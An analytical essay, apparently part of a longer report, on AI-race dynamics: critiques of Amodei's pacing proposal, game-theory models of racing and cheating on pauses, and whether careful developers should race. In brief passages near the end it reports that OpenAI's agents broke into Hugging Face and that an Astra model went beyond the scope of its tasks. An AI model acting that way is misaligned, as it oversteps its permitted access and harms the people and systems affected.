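Critics of Amodei's plan doubt that AI companies should design the rules for their own industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could abandon them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose huge fines. He thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

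Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned much less than the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from the company's investors. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

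METR's unfavourable findings are some evidence that it judges independently, and it took no money from Anthropic for the October study. But METR could not make Anthropic publish the evidence or change its plans. A law could require access and fund it through a levy on the whole industry, which would address Karpf's points about authority and funding. It would be harder to stop evaluators from leaving for better-paid jobs.

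Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. On the day of the first essay, Anthropic's public policy chief called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models. Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The fairer complaint is that a leading company has too much influence over the details. Legislators can reduce that influence by listening to other experts and keeping the power to enforce existing law. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency has since begun to investigate both companies.

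The investor Chamath Palihapitiya more bluntly accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. The first essay partly supports this, since it says pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Rules about recalling or monitoring a model would also be hardest on open-weight developers, who lose control of their models once they publish them.

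Whether pacing protects the leader depends on the type of limit. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability would let other companies catch up while the leader waited. OpenAI and SpaceX support the plan, which suggests that at least some rivals do not expect to lose by it, although SpaceX also sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic. A safety rule can be sound even if it benefits the company that proposes it, so legislators should judge each rule by its effects and ask whether a less restrictive one would work as well.

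### Antitrust law and companies that stay out

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. A company can admit evaluators, publish its loss or delay its own model without other companies' agreement. But Pachocki's proposal requires a joint promise to stop at a particular limit, which Altman's answer does not cover. Congress could exempt such agreements, or make them unnecessary by imposing the limit itself. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, but that the White House may resist a new law.

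Companies that did not take part in a slowdown would also limit how long it could delay the frontier. Suppose the leaders slow to half speed while an outsider three months behind, roughly the lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, continues at the leaders' old pace. The outsider would catch up in six months. The leaders would have made three months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown would have delayed the frontier by three months. If the leaders slowed down more, the outsider would catch up sooner, and the delay would still equal their original three-month lead.

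The true lead may be longer, since companies have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders may slow down when they have less to copy. Even so, three months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. To get that much time, governments would have to slow the outsiders as well, by restricting their chips or persuading them to join.

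## When does racing make everyone less safe?

AI companies worry that if they slow down, a rival may overtake them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when this worry is a good reason to race and when it leads companies into a danger that none of them wants.

Game theory's basic tool is a table of *payoffs*, numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A player's *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If both players are making best replies, neither can gain by changing only their own choice. This result is called an *equilibrium*, and it can still be bad for everybody.

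### Two games

Suppose that companies A and B can each develop AI carefully or race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first. For now, assume that racing cannot cause a disaster.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by being careful. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both race and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

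Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster, which both companies value at −12. The payoff for racing against a careful rival falls from 8 to 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 12 = 5. The other payoffs that involve racing fall in the same way:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | −0.1, 5 |
| A races | 5, −0.1 | 1.6, 1.6 |

A should now be careful if B is, because 6 is more than 5, but A should still race if B races, because 1.6 is more than −0.1. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. It has two equilibria, one in which both companies are careful and one in which both race. Trust is enough to keep both companies careful in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company gains by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to be careful.

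Whether AI resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore depends on how bad an unsafe win would be. In this example, the game becomes a stag hunt once the payoff from disaster falls below about −5.3.

Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival here, however bad the disaster, because the rival has already exposed both companies to a 15 percent risk and a second racer doesn't increase it. If a second racer raised the risk to 25 percent, a company should be careful even against a racing rival once the disaster is worse than −13. People who want to race because others will do it anyway should therefore ask how much danger their own racing would add.

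A single technology can involve both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, gives the example of nuclear weapons. If a weapon costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, building weapons is a prisoner's dilemma. Using them is closer to a stag hunt, since each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. Because the formula leaves out disasters that would hit both countries, it can't show that racing is in their interest. It describes how governments would behave if they thought only about falling behind, which they may well do.

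### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the shared disaster back in. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts, and pausing carries none. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how costly it would be to lose control of it. There are four possibilities:

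| Name | Who pauses? | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Neither state | Both fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe, especially if they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both or neither | Each would pause if it expected the other to pause |
| Subversion | Only the leader | The leader fears a catastrophe, but the other state sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe harmony | Both states | A catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it |

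Pausing becomes easier if the winner's advantage is smaller or if neither state is sure what it would take to succeed. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Opinion polls are only indirect evidence of how governments weigh that danger. The model also leaves out secret cheating. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, though the mathematics does not depend on their affiliation.

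Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. A disaster is possible only when the more capable company is ahead of that knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If λ is the effective rate of disaster when the companies race, there are three cases:

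- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle case is much like a stag hunt, because both companies prefer pacing but a company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead. Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, so companies will pace themselves at lower levels of danger.

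In the low-risk case, both companies earn more by racing. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. A disaster could also kill other people, so a risk too small to stop the companies from racing might still be far too large for everyone else.

### Racing to the Precipice

In practice, developers can choose how careful to be, and some start with a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

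Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, which know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D (Δ in the paper). If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The rival then compares two payoffs:

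- If it undercuts the leader, it wins and gets almost s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e).

The rival benefits from undercutting when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the rival to undercut. That level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

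With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader cannot be any safer than that without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At 0.6, both choices are worth 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by undercutting.

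| Lead | Chance of disaster, e = 0.25 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The leader would rather be safe, but it takes these risks because caution could let a close and hostile rival win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

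The model is a simplification in which the higher score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses its safety level once. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers might become much more careful if they thought their work was dangerous. OpenAI's decision to slow the development of Astra suggests that this can happen. Another commenter noted that a race to a finish line differs from an arms race, in which each side tries to stay ahead. AI has elements of both, since companies profit from every advance along the way.

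### More rivals and more information

The race is usually more dangerous when there are more teams or when the teams know more about capabilities. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
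| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When more teams compete, the top two are usually closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams but 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead.

Knowing about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous because teams can better judge when a gamble might succeed. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are nearly level will keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. However, when enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters a lot, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then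 less likely to win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the danger of public information depends partly on the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, luck matters too. A team whose score is higher by k wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

Here m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If k is 0.3, the better team wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 10. Public information was safer than private information except when m was high. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, and at lower m this outweighs the danger from rivals that discover they are close. Publishing capabilities might therefore make AI more dangerous if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, but it probably makes AI safer if luck and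 later progress matter more.

Neither of these models includes an agreement that somebody could break. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes such an agreement harder to keep. Suppose a company can hide its progress for six months before releasing a model, and the safe pace is half of full speed. By racing in secret, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, companies will keep to a safe pace only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay.

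Information can therefore help or harm, depending on what it is about. Two companies may speed up if they learn that they are nearly level, but proof that both are keeping a promise may prevent this. Evaluators could report whether each company is obeying a limit without ranking the companies. But that takes cooperation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would also make it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

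### When safety research backfires

Better safety research can encourage people to take more risks, even though it seems bound to reduce danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better, and can choose between a more powerful version and a safer one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the powerful version of an AI system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, so a state settles for a weaker version with a 5 percent chance. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10 percent. The state finds this acceptable and deploys the powerful version, which doubles the overall risk from 5 to 10 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. If researchers had cut the risk to 3 percent, everyone would have been safer.

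Risk compensation is a bigger problem between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Bitter enemies are more willing to deploy a dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. This is a reason both to aim for large improvements in safety and to limit deployment, but a poor one for stopping safety research, since even in this model enough progress eventually reduces the danger.

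Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether a big lead is safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to win, a gap between them is safer than a close race. But a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may decide that cutting corners on safety is its only chance, and then the danger falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, the rival can only force the leader to be less careful, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' account it might win by cutting corners itself.

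### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might try to pay its rival not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why this may fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival expects this and refuses the deal. A single large advance payment is no better, because the rival can take the money and race anyway.

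The leader can instead share some of its discoveries if the rival promises not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The rival then stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Both sides also avoid repeating the same research. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can perfectly monitor the other. But when the prize for winning is large, they work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

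The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology is a similar bargain. For AI, it is hard to decide what to share because so much of the research is dual-use. Stafford and Trager assume everyone can measure research in the same units, and they do not model spending on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to that same pace, because none of them could get ahead.

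In practice, companies would publish late and keep some secrets, and foreign rivals and criminals could also use what they published. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of these figures is a forecast, and they are more useful for comparing policies. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, while leaving them free to race, would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

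### How people behave in a race

These models mostly assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

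The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Their rival's previous choice mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a person would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.9. People also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though this was statistically significant in only some analyses.

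Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a mistake could harm everyone. Still, if companies respond to each other in this way, one careless release could set off several more. AI systems may be no steadier, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading language models followed more extreme policies than people in the same game.

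### When cheating is not worth it

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs some way to punish cheats. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat in time, L what the cheat loses if caught, and B what it gains if not. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

This is the same as saying that p must be greater than B/(B + L).

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example in which two countries each get 2.5 if both pause. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1.0 if it is, because the other country starts racing again. A cheating country therefore gains 0.7 (B) if it isn't caught and loses 1.5 (L) if it is, so the chance of catching it in time (p) must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, to deter it. It would cheat if p were 25 percent (an expected gain of 0.53 against an expected loss of 0.38)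 but not if p were 40 percent (0.42 against 0.60).

An agreement can thus hold even if most cheats would succeed. But that depends on the prize:

| Gain from cheating unnoticed (B) | Chance of detection needed if L is 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 83% |
| 30 | 95% |

If secret work could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, B would be enormous and monitoring would have to be nearly perfect. That would be hard to achieve when a government might be able to hide 10,000 chips. The condition also assumes that a government correctly estimates its chances of being caught. One that wrongly thinks it can't be caught will cheat anyway.

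L, the cheat's loss from being discovered, depends on how the other country responds. In Gan's example, the country that discovers the cheating gets 1.0 by racing again and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to race is believable. If racing again were so dangerous that waiting was better, that country would keep waiting, and the cheat would lose nothing by being discovered.

An agreement may also get harder to keep over time. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 months two years later. The other country would have less time to respond, so monitoring would have to be about twice as intensive. Monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth after 19 months, or after about 32 months if it cost half as much.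 The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates mean little, but the example suggests that a pause should also limit the growth of compute. Gan leaves out the harm from inspectors learning military secrets, which could make monitoring much less worthwhile than its budget suggests.

### Is AI an arms race at all?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 article for Time that the arms-race comparison may be wrong. A country in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to win, she wrote, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but somebody may run because they think another person might run first and less carefully.

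People often reply that companies and countries are obviously racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show that racing is good for them. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry is a poor reason for any city to join in.

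The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Grace also points out that the players' interests may differ from everyone else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' investors and researchers may care a lot. In an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing it, as well as trying to build a safer one first.

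Grace is right that a race can be a mistake for everyone in it. Her argument is most persuasive when each additional racer adds to the danger, as in the example where a second racer raises the risk from 15 to 25 percent. It is less persuasive when one reckless rival is enough to cause a disaster and nobody can stop them, because then caution offers little protection. The players' beliefs also matter. If two governments are in a stag hunt but both think it is a prisoner's dilemma, they will race anyway, so better evidence about the danger could change what they do even if nothing else about their rivalry changes.

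## Should the most careful developer try to be first?

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still want one particular company to race, arguing that if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, it should be somebody who takes the danger seriously. Anthropic calls its own work "a calculated bet" of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave. It thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

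This can work even if the careful company does not win outright. A company with a lead can hold a model back for more testing without immediately falling behind, show that a precaution is practical, and warn governments about a new capability before anyone else has it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a further reason, which is that researchers far behind the frontier might study the wrong systems. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If advanced models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need such models to produce convincing evidence of it.

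### Three organisations, one argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. Until 2006 its official mission was still to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in a video: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The quote appears in the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a post that criticises MIRI's plan to build such an AI.

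People who knew MIRI disagree about how long it kept to this plan. One commenter, who had spent time with its researchers for about a decade, remembered its aims as solving alignment, building a research field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. MIRI now says its efforts failed and wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

OpenAI began with similar reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced its existence the next month.

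In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

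If companies kept such promises, the last stage would be much less dangerous, because careful developers would work together. But OpenAI gets to decide whether a rival qualifies. The charter is still on its website, but Altman does not repeat the promise in *Our principles* (2026) and expects only periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts". In September OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model came meaningfully close to AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A rival a few months behind would presumably meet the two-year test, but OpenAI is still competing with all its rivals.

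Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that they hoped to make the whole industry's AI less risky than it would have been without the company. That is the right standard, though nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly in response to an existing leader. Distrust of the leader has so far led to more competitors, which usually make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

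### Will somebody build it anyway?

Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states applies the careful-developer argument to countries. Delaying AI's benefits would do real harm, which Amodei knows personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

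The claim that a halt is infeasible is weaker for frontier models than for AI research in general, because few companies can train such models and governments know who they are. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, sees "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. This belief can be partly self-fulfilling, since each company's work gives the others a reason to think AI is unstoppable. Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute's plan also made it very hard for advocates of a pause to attract attention and money.

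In a reply to Dai, Steven Byrnes says he thinks superintelligence depends more on ideas than on compute, so people can delay it but not prevent it. He also points out that listing a plan's faults does not show that another plan is better. For example, if the institute had succeeded, a few people would have had enormous power, but the same might happen if any other project succeeded.

Byrnes may be right about the long run, because training keeps getting cheaper. But governments still have some time to act, and careful people can use that time for something other than racing.

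### How much harm can a careful company do?

Suppose that a careless company would build advanced AI with a 40 percent chance of disaster, and a careful one with a 20 percent chance. The careful company enters the race and wins with probability q. Its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds x to the chance of disaster whoever wins. The chance of disaster is then:

q × 20% + (1 − q) × 40% + x

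Entering reduces the danger only if x is less than q × 20 percentage points. The limit is much lower if the company is less careful than it thinks:

| Chance that the careful company wins | Limit on x if its own risk is 20% | Limit on x if its own risk is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 30% | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 2.5 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the company really is more careful and whether it speeds up the others.

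Companies are poor judges of their own carefulness. If five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Their stated aims don't help much either, because companies can change those aims. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business.

Dai raises a harder problem: advanced AI may have dangers that a small team would miss or could not explain to others. No such team could ever be confident enough to justify switching on a world-altering AI. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which makes its plan pointless, and a team that did launch would be reckless. One commenter answers that a careful team is valuable precisely because it can stop, and says that MIRI did so when it realised its confidential research was not going to work.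 That is to MIRI's credit, but stopping was easier because it had no customers or shareholders to disappoint.

There is some evidence that careful people speed up the race. Dai notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replies that this came from talking about AI, which the institute could have done without trying to build it. He doubts that DeepMind's founders were afraid of losing to the institute. If he is right, the institute's warnings sped up AI more than its project did, and people who only want to warn the public risk speeding it up too.

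Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up its rivals. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By 2026, some Claude models were advancing the frontier. Amodei now acknowledges a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence on safety but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

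### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Anthropic once promised to stop training a model that crossed a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its main safety goals.

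This reasoning is understandable when leads are so short, but a company that will slow down only if its rivals do gives up much of the benefit of having a careful leader.

OpenAI has since done some of what Anthropic stopped promising. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Its preparedness framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously committed to such a slowdown because of cyber risks.

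OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By then, OpenAI had isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and begun monitoring everything such models did inside the company. It released Astra to businesses first so they could fix their own weaknesses.

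Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that at the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The decision applied only to that version, so OpenAI could still release a successor.

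A company gives up more by withholding a finished model than by promising to be careful, so this is good evidence that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI did not lose its position because of the August slowdown either, since it said at the release that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. But the slowdown lasted only weeks and came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the whole industry was under scrutiny. Companies may be less careful when they are under less scrutiny.

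Commercial pressure is also growing. Martin notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Share prices of AI companies fell after their leaders called in September for a slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed for its own sale. He finds that Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally but pace its research only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its main business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals, and that it has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that unchecked recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI. Some of the filing is legal caution, because companies have to tell investors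 what could go wrong, but a spending commitment is harder to reverse than a position taken in an essay.

### Is the lead long enough?

A careful leader also has to solve the safety problem before its rivals catch up. Suppose it is three months ahead, and the remaining safety work is equally likely to take any length of time up to two years. If the leader stops to do this work, the chance that it finishes before a rival catches up is 3/24, or about 13 percent. If it doesn't finish in time, it must either launch an AI that it doesn't know is safe or let the rival overtake it.

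In *Core views*, Anthropic describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing methods are largely enough to align advanced AI. In intermediate ones, a disaster is plausible but a major research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Being first helps most in the intermediate scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, a less careful company would probably align its AI too, and in a pessimistic one, the careful company's AI is as dangerous as anybody else's.

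Anthropic says its job in a pessimistic scenario would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. But it warns that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. A company that intends to stop in a pessimistic scenario could therefore recognize too late that it is in one.

### A race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. He insists this is different from hurrying to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. The company tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to give rivals commercial reasons to copy them.

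Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

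Several practices do seem to have spread:

- In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. OpenAI published its preparedness framework later that year, and kept to it with Astra after Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause.
- Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and OpenAI later released Astra in phases.
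- Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman quickly promised the same.

None of these cases proves that one company copied another, because the companies all faced the same dangers and pressure from the same government. Lower standards can spread as well. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

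A race to the top would still make entering easier to justify. Suppose the careful company's example cuts the careless company's risk from 40 to 30 percent. If the careful company has a 30 percent chance of winning, its entry now reduces the danger as long as x is below 13 points, up from 6. Even a company with no chance of winning would reduce the danger if x were below 10.

This supports one of Mowshowitz's criticisms. He argues that by racing to build superintelligence while also racing to the top, Anthropic encourages other companies to do both. He thinks it could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he says the effect would be weaker. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, rivals could copy all of them and still cause a disaster.

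### Making safety advance faster than capabilities

Another aim is for safety research to advance faster than capabilities, whoever is in the lead. Anthropic says it wants to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which means speeding it up more than everything else.

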